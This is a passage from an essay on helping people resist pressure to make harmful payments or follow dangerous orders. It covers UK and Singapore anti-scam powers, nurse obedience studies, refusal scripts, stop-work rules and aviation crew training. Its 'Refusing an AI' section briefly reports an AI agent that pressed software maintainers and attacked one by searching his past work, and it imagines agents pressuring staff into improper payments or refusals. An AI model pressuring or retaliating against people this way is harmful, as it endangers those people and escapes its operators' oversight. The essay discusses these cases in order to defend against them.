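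Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) adds that the bank must normally tell the customer about the delay and the reason for it by the end of the next business day. The power covers only sterling transfers within the UK that the payer starts, which excludes card payments. It might also not cover a payment made under threat, since a person can threaten someone without fraud or dishonesty.

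A four-day delay may outlast a false deadline, but a scammer's relationship with a victim can last for years. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, says that victims of romance scams make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise what is happening. It also says that banks often need the police to help "break the spell". If the customer still wants to pay after four days, the delay gives the bank no new right to refuse. Firms told the FCA that a customer whose bank refused might pay through another.

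The UK also gave banks a financial reason to stop these payments. Since 7 October 2024, they have had to reimburse most victims for up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the payments regulator commissioned, found that the average monthly value of scam transfers was about 21% lower in the year after the rule took effect than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Banks spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration.

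The evaluation had no control group, because the rule applied to every bank at once. Scams fell most at the banks that previously had the highest rates. Frontier Economics takes this as a sign that the rule worked, but banks tend to improve after an unusually bad year anyway. Some fraud may also have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover, such as transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges. Frontier Economics didn't assess the power to delay payments, which began in the same month as the rule, so these figures don't show how much of the fall was due to delays.

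More recent figures look worse. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that people lost £316 million to scams of this type in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier. Those figures come from UK Finance, which counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays. Some of the increase may come from older investment scams that victims were slow to recognise. UK Finance argues that the evaluation misses many investment scams because victims are slow to recognise them. Both points are reasonable, and the evaluation's data ends too early to show whether scams increased in 2026.

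Singapore's Protection from Scams Act 2025 allows much more than a four-day delay. If the police have reason to believe that someone will send money to a scammer, and consider an order necessary to protect that person, they can order banks to suspend the person's transfers, cash machine access and credit. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it five times, to a maximum of 180 days. They are supposed to issue one only when everything else has failed. The person can apply for money to live on, and can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final.

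Sun expected five to ten orders a month, but the police issued 18 in the first year. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026) reports that by 15 February 2026, the police had lifted one of the first 12 orders because they thought the person was no longer at risk. Two had reached the 180-day maximum, and the other nine were still in force. Ten of the 12 people had asked for money for daily expenses, and the police had approved it.

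Only three orders had ended, and only one of those because the danger seemed to have passed. The ministry's figures don't show whether the other two people went on to pay the scammer. Total scam losses in Singapore fell by S$89.6 million between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but 18 orders can't explain much of that, since each would have had to prevent a loss of about S$5 million to account for all of it. The low number of orders could mean that the police usually persuade people without one, or that they often arrive too late.

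A determined victim can also get around an order. The order covers banks and credit but not cryptocurrency exchanges or electronic wallets, and it doesn't stop someone else from paying for the victim. Singapore's police report that fraudsters still collect cash, gold and luxury watches in person. Goh said that some also coach victims on what to tell bank staff, which makes it harder for a bank to notice a suspicious payment.

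### Overriding competent adults

Controls like these raise few questions about freedom at the clerk's company. The company owns the money and can require two signatures to spend it, and a hold on the payment would enforce what the clerk herself thinks is right.

It is different when the state stops people from spending their own money. During the debate in Singapore, member of parliament Hazel Poa proposed letting people opt out of the scheme, arguing that they have a right to decide how to use their money. Sun replied that an order is temporary and a last resort, and that people are responsible if they keep paying after 180 days. She had also argued that families, and sometimes the government, end up supporting people who lose their savings.

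A common justification for intervening is that the victim isn't getting what she wants. The woman in Sun's example wanted to help her future husband, but he didn't exist. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that an official may pull a man back from a bridge known to be unsafe if there is no time to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But Mill thought that when the danger is uncertain, the official should only warn the man and let him decide. Singapore's orders are for people who have already had repeated warnings, so Mill's argument supports the orders only if the police are almost certain there is a scam.

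The police and banks will sometimes be wrong. Suppose 1 payment in 1,000 is a scam, and a bank's system flags 80% of the scams and 1% of the honest payments. Out of 100,000 payments, it would flag 80 scams and 999 honest payments, so only about 1 flagged payment in 13 would be a scam. That might be acceptable if the bank only delays flagged payments for a few hours, but freezing someone's accounts for a month requires much stronger evidence about that person.

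A freeze can also affect people who were not involved. Singapore's orders apply to joint accounts, so a spouse may need help from the police to get at the money. The orders also stop automatic bill payments. The government considered exempting some of these payments, but banks said this would require major changes to their systems, and in March 2026 the ministry decided not to make it a priority.

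Letting people opt out would respect their choice, but a fraudster would tell his victim to opt out. A compromise would be to let anyone opt out, with a month's delay before the change takes effect. People who object on principle could leave the scheme, while someone under pressure to act immediately would still be protected.

Another approach is to disable the account that receives the money. Under the law passed in September 2026, Singapore's police can order a bank to disable an account for up to 30 days, with one extension of the same length, if they suspect it is involved in scams. The victim keeps control of her other money and can still pay anyone else. The account's owner, rather than the victim, bears the risk of a mistake, and CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026) reports that members of parliament worried about innocent people losing access to their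 accounts. An owner who had nothing to do with a scam can appeal, or ask the police for money to cover daily expenses and rent.

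## Making it easier to refuse

Freezing a victim's account overrides what she wants to do. The clerk doesn't need to be overridden, because she already thinks the payment is wrong. She makes it because refusing would harm her too much, so another way to protect her is to reduce that harm. In the earlier model, she gave in to the hint about her contract because the harm to her from refusing (7) outweighed the badness of the payment (6). If that harm fell to 5, she would refuse without anyone having to convince her.

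Making it easier to refuse helps only people who already see the problem. Someone who believes a forged invoice is real will pay it no matter how easy it is to refuse, and so will someone who hasn't read it.

### Two studies of nurses

Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes two often-cited hospital experiments on how readily people refuse a dangerous order. In 1966 Charles Hofling and colleagues had a researcher phone 22 nurses on night duty. He called himself Dr Smith, whom none of them had met, and asked each nurse to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten, although the label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. The drug wasn't on the ward's stock list, and hospital rules didn't allow nurses to give medication on a telephone order. Dr Smith said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes.

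Of the 22 nurses, 21 went to give the drug. The pills were placebos, and a hidden observer stopped each nurse before she reached the patient. The researchers also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse. The comparison is rough because most of them were students and nobody was pressuring them.

Rank and Jacobson tried a version closer to everyday practice in 1977, with the opposite result.

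| | Hofling and colleagues | Rank and Jacobson |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | A doctor the nurses had never met | Used the name of a doctor they knew |
| Drug | Unfamiliar | Valium |
| Colleagues | Nobody available to ask | Nurses could consult them freely |
| Went to give the overdose | 21 of 22 (95%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |

Chance can't explain a gap this large. The 95% confidence intervals are about 77% to 100% for the first study and 1% to 35% for the second. But three things changed at once, along with the hospital and the decade, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Nurses who knew Valium may have recognised the overdose, which would be a change in belief. A colleague might have confirmed that the dose was wrong, or made it less frightening to say so. Recognising the doctor's name could even have made refusing harder, because the nurses would have to face that doctor again. Both studies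 were too small to give a good estimate of how often nurses obey dangerous orders in general.

Most of Hofling's nurses probably didn't act against their judgement either. In interviews afterwards, about half of the 21 said they hadn't noticed the overdose, and the rest said they had assumed a doctor's dose must be safe. If so, the first group had formed no judgement about the dose, and the second had deferred to someone they thought knew better. The nurses may also have preferred these answers to admitting that they had given in. The difficulty of refusing is clearer from how they treated the rule about telephone orders. They said doctors often broke it and became seriously annoyed if a nurse objected.

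Having colleagues nearby isn't always enough to make people refuse. Simply Psychology also describes a 2020 simulation in which a senior doctor, working with the researchers, gave a wrong drug order to 48 teams resuscitating a child. Half the teams followed it. *Facing hierarchy* put trainee doctors through an obstetric simulation in which a supervisor backed a wrong decision. One trainee recalled assuming that the supervisor's experience justified it. Another didn't challenge her because she was on the staff and the trainee wasn't yet. More information might have helped the first trainee, but the second needed an easier way to object.

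### Company, privacy and time

An ally who refused first helped people refuse in Milgram's experiments but not in Burger's partial replication, so a company shouldn't assume that one dissenting colleague will make everyone else willing to speak up. The colleague also has to be available. *A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses* found that nurses usually checked doctors' orders, often in pairs, but sometimes skipped the check on busy wards.

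The lottery experiments provide better evidence for letting people decide in private, away from the person asking. A mandatory delay or putting the request in writing can give the clerk that chance.

### Giving people the words

Part of the difficulty of refusing is finding something polite to say on the spot. Schlund, Sommers and Bohns (2024), in *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer*, tested a remedy by asking people to hand over their unlocked phones. The experimenter told one group that they could refuse, and told the other to say "I'd rather not" if they wanted to refuse. Both groups heard that refusing wouldn't affect their payment.

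| | Told they could refuse | Given the words |
|---|---|---|
| First study (174 people): felt free to refuse, 1 to 7 | 4.25 | 4.71 |
| First study: handed over the phone | 80% | 70% |
| Second study (323 people): felt free to refuse, 1 to 7 | 4.51 | 4.83 |
| Second study: handed over the phone | 83% | 78% |

People who had the script felt reliably freer to refuse, but the differences in how many complied could be due to chance. When the researchers combined the two studies, the odds of complying were 1.54 times higher without the script, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.99 to 2.37. If 82% of people would comply without the script, about 75% would comply with it, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to about 82%, which would mean no change. A pilot found a far larger drop, from 95% to 58%, but it had only 38 people, too few for a reliable estimate.

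Schlund and colleagues point out that a charity might like a script that makes donors feel freer without reducing donations. Such a script would do almost nothing to prevent harm, and might make things worse, because a clerk who felt free to refuse but paid anyway would look as though she had agreed. Saying "I'd rather not" removes some awkwardness, but it doesn't protect the clerk's contract if the person asking has power over it, and the studies didn't vary how much power that person had.

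In these studies, the person making the request also gave people the words to refuse it. A manager who wants an improper payment won't do that, so the company would have to, for example by adding a button to the payment screen that sends a standard reply: "I can't release this without a purchase order."

### Rules and the authority to stop

A rule can make refusal the default. If no payment can go out without a purchase order, a clerk can refuse by citing the rule, without accusing anyone, and her manager has to justify any exception. In Hofling's study, the ban on telephone orders gave every nurse a reason to refuse, but it failed because doctors ignored it so often that a nurse who enforced it would have been the one causing trouble. When software enforces a rule, people can't ignore it as easily.

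Rules can't anticipate every danger, so some industries also give workers a general right to stop work. *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (Sallman and Engler, 2022), a United Steelworkers union guide, defines stop-work authority as workers' right to stop unsafe work until somebody has investigated the hazard and dealt with it. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013) added this authority to the US safety rules for offshore oil and gas. Under the rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?*, everyone must be able to stop work or decline a task "without fear of reprisal" when there is imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. According to OSHAcademy, work can resume only when the person with "ultimate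 work authority" on the facility decides that the danger doesn't exist or has passed. That person should record the decision in writing.

Giving workers the right to stop unsafe work doesn't remove their fear of using it. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* cites a survey in which many employees feared retaliation if they did. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, note that stop-work policies often oblige workers to stop unsafe work, which lets a company blame them if they carry on and there is an accident. But in earlier focus groups, workers valued being able to cite a policy as their reason for stopping.

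Havinga and colleagues found that repair crews at a water company often stopped jobs and thought little of it, usually handing the job to a better-equipped crew. One of the researchers spent three months there, including shifts with six crews. The crews found stopping easy when they could treat it as choosing the best way to get the job done rather than as a safety decision, an approach that neither the policies nor assertiveness training had aimed at. Safety procedures sometimes made them consider stopping but rarely led them to stop, because the next crew would probably have had the same problem. This is one company, and nobody there was pressing the crews to do something they thought wrong. Still, it suggests that the clerk would find it easier to pass a payment to a specialist than to refuse it outright. She would have to pass on her doubts too, or the manager could get the payment through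 by waiting for a colleague who didn't share them.

People who stop something dangerous may also need to report whoever asked for it. eCFR, the US government's online collection of federal regulations, lists a separate requirement on reporting unsafe working conditions alongside the offshore stop-work rules. The clerk's reporting channel has to lead to someone her manager doesn't control, because one that runs through him would be worthless to her.

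### What aviation's crew training achieved

Aviation has the best-documented programme for getting people to challenge their superiors. Crew resource management, teamwork training for flight crews, began in the early 1980s after accidents in which captains missed or dismissed warnings. Early courses focused on making junior crew more assertive.

In *Team training in the skies*, Salas, Burke and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of crew resource management courses and found that trainees generally liked them, learned from them and behaved differently afterwards. A later review, *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), covered 28 accounts, some from medicine, shipping, offshore oil and nuclear power. Trainees again liked the courses, but the results for learning and behaviour were mixed. Neither review could establish whether the training had improved safety. Serious accidents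 are so rare that the figures might not show the effect of even a useful course.

Decades of training haven't ended silence in the cockpit. In *Silence that may kill* (2012), 1,751 crew members reported keeping quiet in half of the situations where they could have spoken up. Their main reasons were fear of damaging relationships, fear of punishment and pressure to keep operations moving. Promising no reprisals addresses only the fear of punishment.

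*Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) analysed cockpit recordings from 172 accidents. Someone had raised a safety concern in all but two. On one flight, the engineer warned twice that the aircraft was losing speed, but the others were busy looking for a light that marked the runway approach, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. Crew members repeatedly ignored or dismissed concerns in 33 of the accidents, and they listened less to junior colleagues than to senior ones. People raised fewer concerns where crews listened badly, although this explained only about 4% of the variation between accidents.

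The two studies differ partly because most situations aren't life-threatening. People may speak up when they are about to crash but stay quiet about a minor breach of procedure, and the clerk's payment is more like the minor breach. The recordings also don't show that speaking up is useless, because flights where a warning prevented an accident aren't in the sample.

Noort and colleagues found that crews listened better after the training began, though not in countries where people readily accept differences in rank. Crews also spoke up less over the years, which the researchers hadn't expected. They suggest that a captain who listens the first time doesn't need to be told again. Airlines adopted the training at different times, and much else about flying changed over the same period, so the improvement in listening may not be due to the training. But the recordings are still a strong reason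 to train the person who hears the objection as well as the person who raises it.

### Refusing an AI

No known experiment has tested these measures on people who work with or for an AI agent, so they are proposals based on the evidence about human requesters and the few known cases of AI agents pressing people.

Objections should reach someone besides the agent. MJ Rathbun's operator mostly left the agent to answer maintainers itself, so their objections went to the software that had caused them. If the clerk has doubts about a payment requested by the finance director's assistant, her objection should go to a person who can stop the payment and doesn't answer to the director, such as an auditor. The payment should stay on hold until that person replies, so that it won't go through if her objection is ignored.

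The agent also shouldn't learn who refused. MJ Rathbun could attack Scott Shambaugh because it knew his name and could search his past work. If an agent is told only that accounts declined a request because it had no purchase order, it can still correct an honest mistake, but it doesn't know whom to pressure. The company would keep the name in a record that the agent can't read. This won't hide much in a department of two people, and it fails if the agent can read the staff's email or if the director asks for the names.

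Rules for appeals are harder to settle, because some refusals are mistakes and an agent may have good evidence against them. But an agent can keep asking indefinitely. Suppose the clerk has a 5% chance of giving in to each request, regardless of earlier ones. Over 20 requests, the chance that she gives in at least once is 64%. The agent could therefore have one written appeal to someone other than the clerk, and only if it has new information. As on an offshore platform, one named person would decide whether to go ahead and would record the reason. That person would become an obvious target for pressure and would need the same protection as the clerk.

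Software could also take the place of the ally who refuses first. If the payment system blocks a request before the clerk sees it, she only has to leave the block in place, and she can truthfully tell her manager that the system won't accept the request. It is uncertain whether software would give people courage, because they seem to feel little social pressure from an AI and so may feel little support from one.

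A company could test this in a drill. An AI agent would send staff both improper requests and unusual but legitimate ones, and a random half of the staff would have an easy way to refer a request to someone else. Before staff acted on each request, the company would ask them privately what they thought of it, to learn whether the option helped those who already had doubts. The drill needs legitimate requests because otherwise a design that made people refuse everything would score best.

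### What easier refusals cost

People will also refuse more things that they should have done. Suppose the clerk gets 1,000 payment requests a year, 10 of them improper, and the company makes refusing easier. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Refusing is hard | Refusing is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Improper requests refused, out of 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Honest requests refused, out of 990 | 5 | 25 |

The company stops three more improper payments and delays 20 more honest ones. If an improper payment costs £40,000, the change saves £120,000 and is worthwhile unless each extra delay costs more than £6,000. If improper payments average £500, the change saves only £1,500 and isn't worthwhile if each extra delay costs more than £75. Making it easier to refuse therefore makes most sense for large or irreversible actions that can wait a day.

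Some actions can't wait. A nurse who refuses to give a correct dose in an emergency may harm the patient, and doctors sometimes have a good reason to order an unusual dose. The nurse needs someone who can answer her questions within a minute or two, such as an on-call pharmacist, more than she needs the right to refuse.

False alarms can also wear out the people who deal with them. In the table, the share of the clerk's refusals that are right falls from half to about a quarter when refusing becomes easy. An auditor who finds nothing wrong three times out of four may start approving payments without checking them carefully, or may come to see the clerk as a nuisance, which would make it harder for her to refuse again. Havinga and colleagues cite an argument by the safety researcher Woods that organisations should support people who stop work even when they turn out to be wrong. That is easier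 if a mistaken refusal causes little disruption, as when another crew finishes the job the same day.

Refusing can be the harmful act. An AI agent might press a maintainer to reject a security fix, or press the clerk to withhold a payment that a hospital's supplier needs before delivering. Anything that makes refusing easier would then help the agent, so somebody has to review refusals as well as approvals when a delay could hurt people.
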